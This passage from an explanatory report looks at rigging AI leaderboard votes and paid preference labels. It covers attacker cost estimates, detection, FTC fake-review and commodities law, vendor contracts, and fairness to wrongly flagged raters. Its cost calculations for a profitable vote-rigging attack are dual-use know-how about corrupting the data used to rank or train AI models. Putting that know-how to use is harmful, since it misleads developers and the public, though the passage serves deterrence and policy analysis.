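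The other terms in the formula can matter more. If solving a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to stop bots) costs a fifth of a cent, solving 45,000 adds only $90. Rejecting repeated prompts adds the $99,000 calculated earlier, though not for a developer who checks its own logs.

Detection adds little to the dollar cost of an attack. If the operator discards 52 percent of the false votes before they count, the attacker needs about twice as many. If the operator discards 90 percent, the attacker needs ten times as many, but even under the strictest limit in the table, that takes only about $12,000 in US numbers.

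Suppose a successful attack would raise a bettor's expected winnings by $5,000. With the strictest limit and US numbers, the attack costs about $1,700, including the program and the CAPTCHAs, which leaves a profit of $3,300. About a 6 percent chance of a $53,000 fine would remove that profit. Losing accounts that cost 26 cents each would deter the attacker much less.

### Laws and contracts

Financial regulators can threaten much more than the loss of an account. Market manipulation is a crime in the United States, the UK and most EU countries, and a willful breach of the US Securities Exchange Act can bring up to 20 years in prison. Investigators can demand bank and phone records, as well as the order records and reports from firms described earlier. A feedback platform has only its own records and whatever other companies agree to share.

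The closest law in the United States is probably the Federal Trade Commission's rule on fake reviews, in force since October 2024. National Law Review's *Seeing Stars* (2026) lists six kinds of conduct that it bans, with civil penalties of more than $53,000 per violation. Three of them resemble vote rigging:

- writing, buying or selling reviews by people who don't exist or never used the product
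- paying for reviews on condition that they are positive or negative
- buying or selling fake signs of social media influence, such as followers or likes

It is unclear whether a leaderboard vote counts as a review. The rule's definition includes ratings without text, and a company that paid strangers to vote for its model would be acting much like one that buys five-star ratings. But a leaderboard publishes a score calculated from many votes, and each vote compares two products whose names the voter is not supposed to know.

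The ban on fake indicators of social media influence fits less well, because an AI leaderboard is not obviously social media. According to the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner, the ban applies if the person knew or should have known that the indicator was fake, and if someone could use it to materially misrepresent their influence or importance for a commercial purpose. A rigged top rank might meet the second condition.

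The rule is aimed mainly at businesses. The FTC says that review brokers, advertising agencies and individuals in the business of creating fake reviews can also be liable, so the rule might cover someone who sells votes. It is less likely to cover a gambler who acts alone in casting false votes. It does not seem to cover preference labels that a vendor delivers privately to a developer, because consumers never see them.

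Enforcement has only recently picked up, and none of the cases described here involved AI leaderboards. The FTC sent warning letters to ten companies in December 2025. According to DLA Piper (2025), it withdrew an earlier order at around the same time against Rytr, whose AI writing tools included one for generating consumer reviews. In April 2026 it brought a case against the makers of TruHeight, a supplement for children, alleging among other things that employees had written reviews. The FTC announced that the final order required a payment of $750,000, but the order also settled claims about the product's health benefits. In May the Justice Department and the state of Illinois sued a company that had allegedly invented local repair businesses and given them five-star reviews.

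A bettor who rigs a ranking may also break US commodities law, which bans fraud and manipulation and covers event contracts on federally regulated exchanges. Other laws target the sellers of fake accounts. In April 2025 the UK became the first European country to ban SIM farms, the banks of SIM cards that these sellers use to verify accounts, according to the University of Cambridge.

Contracts can fill some of the gaps. Arena's terms forbid banned users from returning under another name, and require users who break the rules to cover the company's losses. To collect anything, Arena would have to find the person and prove the loss. The terms also allow the company to investigate but do not require it to. A developer that buys labels could demand more from its vendors, such as a report on any suspected group within a few days, records that the developer can inspect, and account codes that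 match those of other vendors. Such a contract would not give anyone the power to obtain a manipulator's bank records.

### Fairness to raters

Losing an account usually does more harm to a paid rater than to a voter on a comparison site, who can usually find another free chatbot. The rater loses income, and perhaps wages for work already done. Outsiders can't tell whether wrongful removal is common, because no labelling firm seems to publish how many raters it removes by mistake, how much pay it withholds from them or how many win an appeal.

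In the base-rate example, a firm that dismissed everyone with one alert would dismiss 396 honest people to catch 52 manipulators. A disproportionate number of those honest people would work in shared offices, use crowded mobile networks or belong to small language groups.

A firm can protect its data by discarding a flagged rater's labels, and still pay for them unless it has proved that rater committed deliberate fraud. Suppose each of the 448 flagged raters is owed $100. Paying them all costs $44,800, of which $5,200 goes to manipulators. Withholding it all would take $39,600 from honest raters.

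Raters need to know enough about an accusation to answer it, but a full explanation would teach manipulators how to avoid the test. One compromise is to show the rater some of the disputed labels and the rule they supposedly broke, without revealing the threshold or which comparisons were planted. The rater might then explain that a relative had borrowed the computer, or that the instructions for that subject were ambiguous. Somebody other than the original analyst should read the reply and decide by a fixed date.

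The EU's Platform Work Directive, which member states had to adopt into national law by December 2, 2026, requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close a platform worker's account. The platform must give its reasons in writing, and the worker can ask for a review. The directive may well cover labelling platforms that use software to manage freelance raters in the EU.

Arena's terms offer voters much less. The company can close an account or remove content without notice, at its sole discretion. A user who objects has to try to settle the dispute by phone or video call before starting arbitration or going to small claims court. In most cases, the user can't recover more than $100 or the amount they paid the company in the previous three months, whichever is greater. These terms may be acceptable for a free service, but they would be a poor model for a firm that people depend on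 for their wages.

Appeals can also improve the tests. If many successful appeals come from one agency or language group, the firm probably has the wrong baseline for those raters and should review the cases of others in the group who did not appeal.
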